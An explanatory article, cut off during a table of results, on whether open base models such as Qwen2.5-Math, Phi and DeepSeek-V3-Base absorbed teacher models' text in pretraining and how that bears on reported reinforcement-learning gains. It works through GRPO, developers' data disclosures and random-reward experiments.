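# Hidden distillation from teacher-written text in open base models

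## Base models, teacher-written text and reinforcement learning from a base model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The first and longest stage of building one is pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation is called a base model. Several companies, including Alibaba (Qwen), Microsoft (Phi) and Meta (Llama), publish base models for anyone to download. Researchers use these open base models as starting points for experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

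Researchers often report large gains in mathematics from such experiments and credit the reinforcement learning. But some of the pretraining text came from other language models, often stronger ones. A base model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions may have learned methods and habits from them, which reinforcement learning may then bring out without having taught them. This is called hidden distillation, in which a teacher model's knowledge or habits pass to a student through ordinary training text, and researchers later make claims about the student without accounting for that transfer.

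### Pretraining and mid-training

For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, pretraining minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the token that actually came next. A model trained only this way continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on what happens after pretraining, gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, a congressional deadline and some facts about the calendar for 2009. A post-trained model gives Bush's name and his dates in office, and stops.

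Most developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any intermediate phase that is longer than fine-tuning, shorter than pretraining, and uses more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions and responses, mixed with some general text. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, during this stage. In the scheme that *ReMiT* (2026) describes, the rate falls quickly from its pretraining plateau to nearly zero as developers introduce the better data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using the stage to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning in particular.

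*OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of mid-training and that the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. Among the aims it lists for mid-training is the large-scale use of synthetic (model-written) data. So the last stage of training for a published "base" model may be full of question-and-answer pairs from another model. The label "base" means only that the developer has not yet run instruction tuning (training on prompts paired with good responses) or reinforcement learning.

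### Two forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. It has two forms, and Lambert traces the language-model versions of both to 2016 work by Kim and Rush.

In one form the student matches the teacher's probabilities. At each position $j$ in a text that follows a prompt $s$, the teacher gives a probability $q_j(k)$ to every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the student, whose own probabilities are $p_j(k)$, minimises

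$$-\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_j(k)\,\log p_j(k).$$

If the teacher puts 0.9 on "1" and 0.06 on "2", training moves the student's probabilities towards both values. This gives the student a lot of information per token, but it requires access to the teacher's probabilities and usually a shared vocabulary, so nobody does it by accident.

In the other form the teacher just writes something, $\hat u$, and the student trains on the text:

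$$-\sum_{j} \log p(\hat u_j \mid s, \hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_{j-1}).$$

Kim and Rush derived this as an approximation. Matching the teacher over every possible output requires a sum too large to compute, so they used one highly probable output in place of all of them. The resulting formula is the same as the pretraining loss above, except for whether the prompt also counts. Pretraining on teacher-written text is therefore distillation, even if the developer doesn't call it that.

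An invented example may help. Suppose an engineer asks a strong model for worked solutions, and one of them reads:

> Problem: What is the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5?
>
> Solution: Let's work step by step. 7 leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, so we need the remainder of $2^{100}$. Since $2^4 = 16$ leaves remainder 1 and $100 = 4 \times 25$, $2^{100} = (2^4)^{25}$ also leaves remainder 1. The final answer is $\boxed{1}$.

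The engineer saves this page with a few million others and mixes the file into the corpus. The training program splits the page into tokens and adjusts the student to predict them, as it does with a recipe or a court ruling, so there is no extra training stage to report. Afterwards the student is slightly more likely to reduce a power by finding its cycle. It is also slightly more likely to open with "Let's work step by step" and to put its answer in a box, which are habits of the teacher unrelated to remainders. The finished parameters hold no record of which page caused these changes. The same page could also have entered the corpus without the developer knowing, if someone had pasted a chatbot's solution into a homework forum and a web crawler had collected it.

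A teacher model can pass on quite a lot through text alone, judging by a case where the developer did it openly. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student then solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek also put Qwen2.5-32B, a base model of the same size, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without the teacher's text, and that model reached 47.0%. This comparison somewhat overstates what teacher-written text would do in pretraining, because the 800,000 samples came last and undiluted, whereas teacher-written pages in a pretraining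 corpus are mixed with much other text, and mid-training falls somewhere between the two.

### Reinforcement learning with a program as the judge

Most of the reinforcement learning discussed here is RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces its own working, and a program checks the answer and assigns a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and puts its answer, 77, in a box. A short script extracts the boxed number and compares it with the key. For programming problems, the code must pass a set of tests.

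The usual algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model, viewed as a rule for choosing what to write. For each question $q$, GRPO first samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from the current model. The checking program gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that answer did than the rest of its group:

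$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and is much of the reason for its popularity.

If only the first of four answers to the remainder problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$, and the four add up to zero. (Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, 0.5 here, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) With two correct answers out of four, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer.

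The last step is the update. Write $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) / \pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)$ for the probability of answer $i$ under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big( \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)\right].$$

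The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct answer above contributes $1.73\rho$ until it is 1.2 times as probable as it was. Its contribution then stays at about 2.08, so the push stops. The push against a wrong answer stops once its ratio has fallen to 0.8. The term with $\beta$ penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between the two models' probabilities. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a side effect of the upper limit, which is that tokens that were already probable have more room to increase. This is one proposed explanation of why even random rewards can raise scores.

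*DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio to each token separately and averages over the length of the answer, but every token in an answer still gets the same advantage. So if the one correct solution opened with a phrase from teacher-written text, such as "Let's work step by step", training makes that phrase more likely, whether or not it helped, along with the step that found the cycle of powers.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method needs a decent guesser to begin with. A common measure of guessing ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model gets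 a problem right once in a hundred tries, its pass@16 on that problem is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, so roughly one in seven groups of 16 would contain a correct answer to reinforce.

RLVR may do more than reshuffle what the base model already does. Each update changes what the model samples next, and thousands of small changes might add up to solutions that the base model would almost never have produced. But at least the early updates can only work on the base model's own output, which depends on the corpus.

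### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and "from scratch"

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero experiment made reinforcement learning from a base model popular. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers describe applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, without the usual instruction tuning first. They suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The researchers used a short template that required reasoning and then an answer, each between tags. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question.

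The average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took a majority vote over many answers. The responses grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. (Both score and length also jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer.) The paper presents all this as reasoning that the model developed for itself. Other groups soon tried the recipe on smaller open models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied it to ten of them and gives "zero RL training" as the recipe's common name.

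"Zero" and "from scratch" can be misleading here. "From scratch" means that nobody showed the model worked examples after pretraining, and DeepSeek doesn't claim that the model had no prior knowledge. DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and could already solve about one AIME problem in six when the run began. In classical reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, the policy starts from random parameters, but reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pretrained one. A language model with random parameters would emit noise, the checking program would mark all of it wrong, and every advantage would be zero throughout the run. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek credits the mathematics and code in the corpus with enabling the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from, and acknowledges that some of the crawled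 web pages contained answers by OpenAI models.

According to the supplement, DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from scratch needs a large base model. But they also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model about the same size as the smaller of those two, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Size alone therefore can't explain the failures. The difference in training text is an obvious possible explanation, but the supplement doesn't include enough detail about the failed models to tell whether it is the right one.

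DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B as a control. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data should contain none of the long chains of reasoning that such models write. The gain also held on AIME 2025 (18.1% against 4.6%), whose problems did not exist when the base model came out. This is decent evidence that the gain came from neither memorized test problems nor text written by o1. But it could still come from worked solutions written by ordinary chat models, which were plentiful well before August 2024.

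### The hypothesis and its rivals

Suspicion falls mainly on Qwen, partly because so many experiments use it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives one reason for that popularity, which is that Qwen2.5 base models answer questions most reliably without a template, while Llama and DeepSeek base models need one. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) reports that a form of reinforcement learning with no answer key worked on Qwen2.5 base models but failed to converge on Llama 3 ones. It suggests that the cause is Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which included question-and-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. This is close to the hidden-distillation hypothesis, at least for the habit of answering in a consistent format, but it remains a guess because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually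 works with Qwen 2.5* describes how even random rewards raised the scores of Qwen 2.5 models, though they did little for other families.

The hypothesis can be stated precisely as a comparison between two base models. The first is trained on a corpus $C$. The second is trained on $C'$, the same corpus with the teacher-written part replaced by human-written text of equal length, on the same subjects and at the same level. Hidden distillation predicts that the second model will gain markedly less from the same RLVR run. The teacher-written part is replaced rather than deleted because deletion would also remove a lot of practice at mathematics, so a smaller gain would be expected whether or not the hypothesis is true. The distillation is "hidden" in the sense that an explanation of the model's gains can leave it out, even if nobody concealed it. A developer may describe the synthetic data openly,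 and a later paper on reinforcement learning may still treat the model as a blank start.

Hidden distillation is a claim about where an ability came from, and it is easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that reinforcement learning elicits abilities the model already has, making it use them more reliably, instead of teaching new ones. That could be entirely true of a model that learned its number theory from human textbooks. The other is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. This doesn't require a teacher model either, since people often post competition solutions online.

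The main rival explanations for a large gain make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where the gain comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model recalls test problems or answers from its training data | The gain vanishes on fresh problems, written after the training data was collected |
| Understated starting score | The base model could already solve the problems, but a poor prompt hid it | The gain vanishes when the base model gets a better prompt |
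| General ability | A more accurate base model produces more correct answers to reinforce | The gain tracks the base model's accuracy, whoever wrote the text |
| Hidden distillation | The model absorbed skills or habits from teacher-written text | The gain depends on teacher-written text being in the corpus |

More than one of these can be true of the same model, and they can overlap. For example, a teacher model that rephrases a test problem and solves it produces both contamination and teacher-written text. Evidence against one row doesn't automatically support another. Fresh problems are a good test for contamination but a poor one for hidden distillation, because a method learned from a teacher should work just as well on them. Similarly, a better prompt may show that reinforcement learning added little, but it doesn't explain why the base model could solve the problems.

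General ability is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Developers add teacher-written solutions because they make models more accurate, so the models with the most such text will often be more accurate too, and under both explanations they should gain the most from reinforcement learning. Separating the two explanations requires comparing base models that start at about the same accuracy but differ in who wrote their training text.

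## What developers' reports say about teacher-written text in base models

Separating hidden distillation from general ability requires knowing who wrote a base model's training text, which nobody can determine from the finished parameters. Developers know part of this, and many publish some of what they know in their models' technical reports.

Teachers fall into three groups by their relation to the student. An outside teacher is another company's model, such as the OpenAI models whose text Microsoft used for Phi. A same-family teacher is an earlier or larger model from the same developer. At Alibaba, for example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote mathematics text for Qwen models of every size. An accidental teacher is a model whose answers were already on the web when the developer crawled it. Pretraining treats text from all three in the same way. Developers know the amount and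 source of the text they commission, but can only guess how much of their crawled text was written by models, and by which ones.

### Phi, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

Microsoft's Phi project is the plainest case, since its whole idea was to have large models write lessons for small ones. For phi-1, a Python model from 2023, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write roughly a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises, which they added to 6 billion tokens of filtered code. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) then extended the method to common sense and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They generated textbook-like text on 20,000 topics, putting samples of web text into the prompts for variety. This produced about 20 billion tokens, which they combined with phi-1's 7 billion to form the whole corpus for phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The filtered code was the only part that wasn't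 synthetic. Training ran for 150 billion tokens, 80% of them from the new text, or about six passes over it.

Li and colleagues also trained a model of the same design on filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this model scored below 3%, no better than guessing, while phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing code to work out its answers. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, it scored 17.2% and phi-1.5 scored 34.1%. This is close to the comparison between the corpora $C$ and $C'$, but without any reinforcement learning. Its training data also lacked human-written textbooks on the same 20,000 topics, so the result doesn't show whether phi-1.5 benefited because a language model wrote its textbooks or simply because it had textbooks.

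Some of the teacher's behavior shows up in phi-1.5. Without any instruction tuning, it could follow simple instructions and hold a basic chat, which Li and colleagues tentatively attributed to the exercises and answers in the synthetic textbooks. They also gave several base models the start of a sentence about what an AI would do first after becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B, a web-trained model, continued with a plan to kill people. Phi-1.5 continued with a short lesson on theory of mind, one of the subjects that Microsoft's researchers had generated text on. The lesson included a definition, an example and a sentence that begins "In conclusion".

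By the end of 2024 the recipe had become much more elaborate. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give this mixture for the roughly 10 trillion pretraining tokens of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web pages that a model rewrote | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
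| Code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Language models therefore wrote at least 55% of the text phi-4 trained on. Phi-4 trained on each synthetic page about 14 times and on most web pages once (last column). A mid-training stage of 250 billion tokens followed, with 70% of those tokens drawn from the pretraining mixture.

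The synthetic text came in 50 broad types, each with its own chain of prompts. For mathematics and science, the researchers collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers varied too widely. For the rest, the most common answer served as the answer key. They also gathered tens of millions of human-written problems with solutions, found that many of the solutions were inaccurate, and replaced those with a model's, again using a majority vote. In their tests, human questions worked substantially better than synthetic ones. Much of phi-4's question-and-answer data therefore pairs a human question with a model's solution. Other prompts had a model turn passages from books and web pages into exercises, criticise and revise its own drafts, or write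 the instruction that would have led to an existing piece of code.

Abdin and colleagues have a theory of why teacher-written text teaches so well. A person may work out a solution by moving back and forth on scrap paper, then put the answer first when writing it up. A model training on that page has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the steps. A language model writes from left to right, so its solutions always take their steps in an order that another language model can follow. Abdin and colleagues also point out that model-written text resembles what people will later ask the student to produce. A model that has seen a fact only in forum posts will assign it a low probability in a chat. If they are right, teacher-written text teaches some content and also makes that content more likely to appear in the style of answer that a checking program can later reward.

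One of their experiments gives some idea of what a model learns from teacher-written text. They trained a 13-billion-parameter test model only on synthetic text, repeating each source more than 20 times, and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model whose training data also included web pages. The new model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. When rewritten web pages made up half the text, the gain on MATH was 8.1 points and the loss on TriviaQA was 7.7. The synthetic text apparently taught the model few facts compared with ways of working, which reinforcement learning on mathematics could later bring out.

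The exact share of synthetic text in pretraining may, however, matter less than it seems. Elsewhere in the report, the researchers say that mixtures with even more synthetic text scored slightly better than the one they chose, but that the gap largely closed during post-training. This isn't much of a test, because all the mixtures contained plenty of model-written text and phi-4's post-training added more from GPT-4o.

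### The claim that phi-4 goes "beyond distillation"

Abdin and colleagues write that earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4. Phi-4 beats its teacher, GPT-4o, at answering science and mathematics questions, which they take as evidence that their techniques "go beyond distillation". On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, phi-4 scored 56.1% and GPT-4o 50.6%. On MATH, the scores were 80.4% and 74.6%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the mathematics results, since phi-4 also beat much larger models on the November 2024 American AMC competitions, which took place after Microsoft had collected all of phi-4's training data.

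GPT-4o scored higher on the other 11 of the 13 benchmarks in the same comparison. Some gaps are small, but it led 90.6% to 82.6% on HumanEval and 39.4% to 3.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

The bigger trouble with the argument is that a student can beat its teacher on a test and still owe its methods to the teacher's text. Majority voting is enough to bring this about. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, and an engineer samples five solutions and keeps one with the most common answer. If the samples are independent, at least three of the five will be correct with probability

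$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68,$$

so the saved solutions will be right at least 68% of the time. (If the wrong answers differ from one another, the figure is higher, because two correct answers may then be enough to win the vote.) A student that imitated the saved text perfectly would outscore the teacher's single attempts by eight points, and the teacher would have written every word of it.

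Parts of phi-4's training added information that its teacher, GPT-4o, didn't supply. The researchers ran synthetic code against tests. In post-training, they also searched phi-4's own solutions for single tokens that sharply raised or lowered its chance of reaching the correct answer, and trained it to prefer the better token. They judged correctness using answer keys and test suites, which carry information from outside the teacher. So "beyond distillation" is fair if distillation means copying that can never exceed the original. But it would be wrong to conclude that phi-4 got its mathematics from somewhere other than a teacher.

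Phi-4's win over GPT-4o is also weak evidence about the base model, because the scores belong to the finished chat model. The last step of that model's training used about 850,000 pairs of better and worse answers, built from responses by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself, with GPT-4o as the judge. Phi-4 led phi-3-medium on MATH by 8.9 points before post-training and by 35.8 points after it. The two measurements used different prompts, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the win over GPT-4o depended heavily on post-training.

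### Qwen2.5-Math and the 72-billion-parameter relative

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe how Alibaba made some of the base models that academic groups use most for reinforcement learning. In the first of two rounds, Alibaba collected mathematical web pages with a classifier, removed near-duplicates, and used a very small model to score the remaining pages for quality. It then gave the pages that scored well as reference material to Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large chat model, which extracted and tidied up the question-answer pairs already on the pages and wrote new ones. These pairs, together with the web text, code and exam questions, made up Qwen Math Corpus v1, which has 700 billion tokens. Alibaba continued pretraining three general Qwen2 models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, on this corpus to get the Qwen2-Math base models.

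For the second round, Alibaba turned the largest Qwen2-Math model into a chat model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it on selected solutions and then applying reinforcement learning with GRPO. This model wrote additional mathematics for Corpus v2, which grew to more than 1 trillion tokens and was used to train all three sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. Alibaba also added web pages, books and code, especially in Chinese, so only part of the growth was synthetic. Yang and colleagues report the total sizes but not how much of the text models wrote.

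GRPO had already shaped some of Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining text before any outside group ran GRPO on the model. Researchers who use Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model for reinforcement learning are therefore starting from a model trained partly on the output of a teacher ten times its size, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Alibaba's researchers disclose this in their abstract.

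The pipeline also provides weak evidence about the source of code reasoning, the habit of writing Python inside a solution and predicting its output. Alibaba fine-tuned the teacher, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, only on English step-by-step solutions. It added solutions that use Python only when it fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, after the base models were complete. So if a Qwen2.5-Math base model has the habit, it more likely came from the code in the model's corpus than from the teacher's fine-tuning, though the teacher may also have written some Python unprompted.

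Yang and colleagues call the whole process self-improvement. That name is reasonable for the 72-billion-parameter model, because its teacher was the same size and from the same model family. The student could gain little from the teacher's typical output, so its gain had to come mostly from Alibaba's post-training of the teacher and selection of good text. But the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus, which gave them solutions from a model about 48 and 10 times their size, including many they could hardly have written themselves. For them, the process was distillation from a larger model in the same family. These smaller sizes are the ones most academic groups can afford to train.

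The scores fit this reading. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model scored 55.4% on MATH, above the 51.1% of the general Qwen2-72B base model. After post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched its teacher, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. The student was ahead according to the report's abstract and just behind according to its introduction. Alibaba credits better data and training strategy. These figures don't show how much the teacher's text contributed, because the human-written part of the corpus also grew.

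Alibaba's general models were also trained on teacher-written text. In the Qwen2.5 technical report (2024), the Qwen team says it used the same two models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write training text, and that it added the Qwen2.5-Math data to the general corpus of 18 trillion tokens. The corpus doubled to 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 (2025). The team reports that Qwen2.5 models, including the mathematics and code versions, wrote trillions of those tokens as textbooks, question-answer pairs, instructions and code. Even two trillion tokens would be more than twice the size of Qwen Math Corpus v1.

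### Two base models from 2026

Developers who use another company's model as a teacher sometimes report in detail how they used it. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a 22-billion-parameter model for European languages that a group of universities and companies trained from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens. In the third and last phase, as the learning rate fell to zero, they added about 1.7 million synthetic mathematics samples. They took two existing problem collections, rewrote the questions, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write new answers, and kept only those that Qwen2.5-32B graded at least 9 out of 10. Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote other parts of the training mixture.

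If the mathematics samples averaged 500 tokens, they came to about one token in 5,000 of the total, though their place at the end may have given them more weight than that. The same corpus shows how teachers pile up. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from 72-billion-parameter Qwen models and then taught EuroLLM, so a habit could have travelled through two students. And the EuroLLM team lists Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style pages by the French company Mistral's model Mixtral, under "higher-quality data" next to Wikipedia and books. A reader who searched only the paragraph on synthetic data would miss it. (The Allen Institute for AI goes further with its OLMo models and publishes the training text itself.)

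*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from Yandex's Alice AI Team, also describes its model as "trained from scratch", meaning that training began from random parameters. Yandex's previous model began from the parameters of Qwen3-235B-A22B and so inherited whatever that model had learned from its teachers. But the new base model was released after a final training stage of 280 billion tokens for reasoning and acting as an agent. Anyone who runs reinforcement learning on it "from a base model" will therefore start with a model already trained on long reasoning traces.

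### DeepSeek-V3-Base and the accidental teacher

DeepSeek gives a very different account of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the corpus consisted only of plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. The researchers acknowledge that some of those pages contained a significant number of OpenAI answers, which may have passed knowledge to the base model indirectly. They deny deliberately adding OpenAI's text to the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, and say that all the cooldown data came from ordinary crawling.

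The developers give no figure for the amount, but even a small fraction of a corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens is a lot of text. If OpenAI models had written one token in a thousand, that would be about 15 billion tokens, or three quarters of the new synthetic text that Microsoft made for phi-1.5. This text would be mixed with far more other data than Microsoft's was, and no one would have selected it for quality.

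In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed R1 paper that September, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described the exchange with the referees. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, but that its base model, like most others, had taken in whatever AI-generated text was on the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect from any publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs had repeated the recipe, which suggested it could work without OpenAI's examples.

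That is a good answer to the accusation of deliberate copying. It is much weaker evidence about where the base model's abilities came from, because the labs that repeated the recipe also started from base models, very often Qwen, that had been trained on model-written text.

Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account against the data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that scores developers on openness, gives the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because it is unclear whether the e-books came from DeepSeek's own crawling or from an existing collection. The report does give DeepSeek the point for naming its sources of synthetic data, but that point is based on a description of R1's fine-tuning data, which doesn't cover web pages in the base model's corpus.

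DeepSeek's best evidence is its control run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that predates o1. The resulting model scored far higher on AIME 2024 than Alibaba's own chat version. The run rules out o1 as the teacher, but not another Qwen model, because Qwen2-Math-7B was trained on Corpus v1, which includes question-answer pairs from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Alibaba's chat version started from the same base model, so teacher-written pretraining text can't by itself explain the gap in scores. DeepSeek's longer reinforcement learning evidently made a difference, but this run can't show whether it would have done so on a base model trained without Qwen2-72B-Instruct's solutions.

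The disclosures vary a good deal in how much they pin down:

| Base model | Teacher | Amount of model-written text | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | OpenAI models (outside) | All but 6 billion of about 27 billion tokens | All of pretraining |
| phi-4 | GPT-4o (outside) | At least 55% of training tokens | Pretraining and mid-training |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Two 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat models (same family) | Undisclosed share of over 1 trillion tokens | Continued pretraining |
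| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 models (same family) | Trillions of 36 trillion tokens | Pretraining |
| EuroLLM-22B | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 (outside) | About 1.7 million mathematics samples, plus other text | Mostly the last phase |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | OpenAI models (accidental) | Unknown | Wherever web pages went in |

### Looking for a teacher that nobody has named

When a developer discloses little, researchers can look for signs of teacher-written text in the model's behaviour, such as how a base model handles hard problems without examples in the prompt. Yandex's team gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a 2026 model, 32 attempts at each problem of AIME 2026, and it solved 96.7% of them at least once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which is much larger, stayed close to zero on the team's tests of this kind. With worked examples in the prompt, however, the two scored almost the same on 500 problems from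 MATH, at 81.9% and 80.7%. The difference therefore comes more from whether the models start reasoning at length without examples than from how much mathematics they know. A likely cause is that Qwen3.5's pretraining included long worked solutions, though the test can't show who wrote them.

A cruder sign is a model that gives the wrong name for itself. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek's V3 chat model had introduced itself as ChatGPT in five of eight trials. Training on ChatGPT's answers would explain this, but the model might also have learned the name from the many web pages that quote or discuss ChatGPT. A model that names itself correctly may still have trained on a teacher's text, because a developer can fix the name with a little fine-tuning and leave everything else the model learned from the teacher in place.

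Style is harder to remove. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Recognising a known author in this way is a different task from recognising a model trained on that author's text. The classifier will also always pick one of the five models, even when the text comes from a model that learned from none of them.

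In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took on the harder task of identifying a student model's teacher from the student's writing. They fine-tuned small students on the output of known teachers. Overlap in words and phrases was an unreliable clue. Patterns in the order of parts of speech worked better, since students tended to reuse their teachers' sentence structures. But the researchers knew that the true teacher was on their list, and each student had learned its task from one teacher. A base model may have trained on text from several teachers, mixed with trillions of tokens from people. Any chat version has also been fine-tuned, which could have introduced another style.

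## Experiments that reward Qwen models at random or for wrong answers

Developers' reports can show that a base model was trained on a teacher's text, but not whether that text matters once reinforcement learning begins. One way to investigate this is to reward answers at random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something else, most likely abilities the model already had.

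Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math in *Spurious Rewards*. Rewarding the model at random raised its score about three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. The researchers posted the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### Five rewards for the same model

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics questions with answers. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and the training program made eight updates from these 1,024 answers. The researchers did not penalize the model for drifting away from the original. Each run used a different rule to decide whether an answer received a reward of 1 or 0, and lasted 300 steps. The researchers tested the models on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems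 from MATH, on which the base model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | Answers that receive a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers from the model before training | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | Those that match the most common answer, on questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 points |
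| Random | Each answer with probability one half, whatever it contains | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those with anything at all inside a box | 13.8 points |

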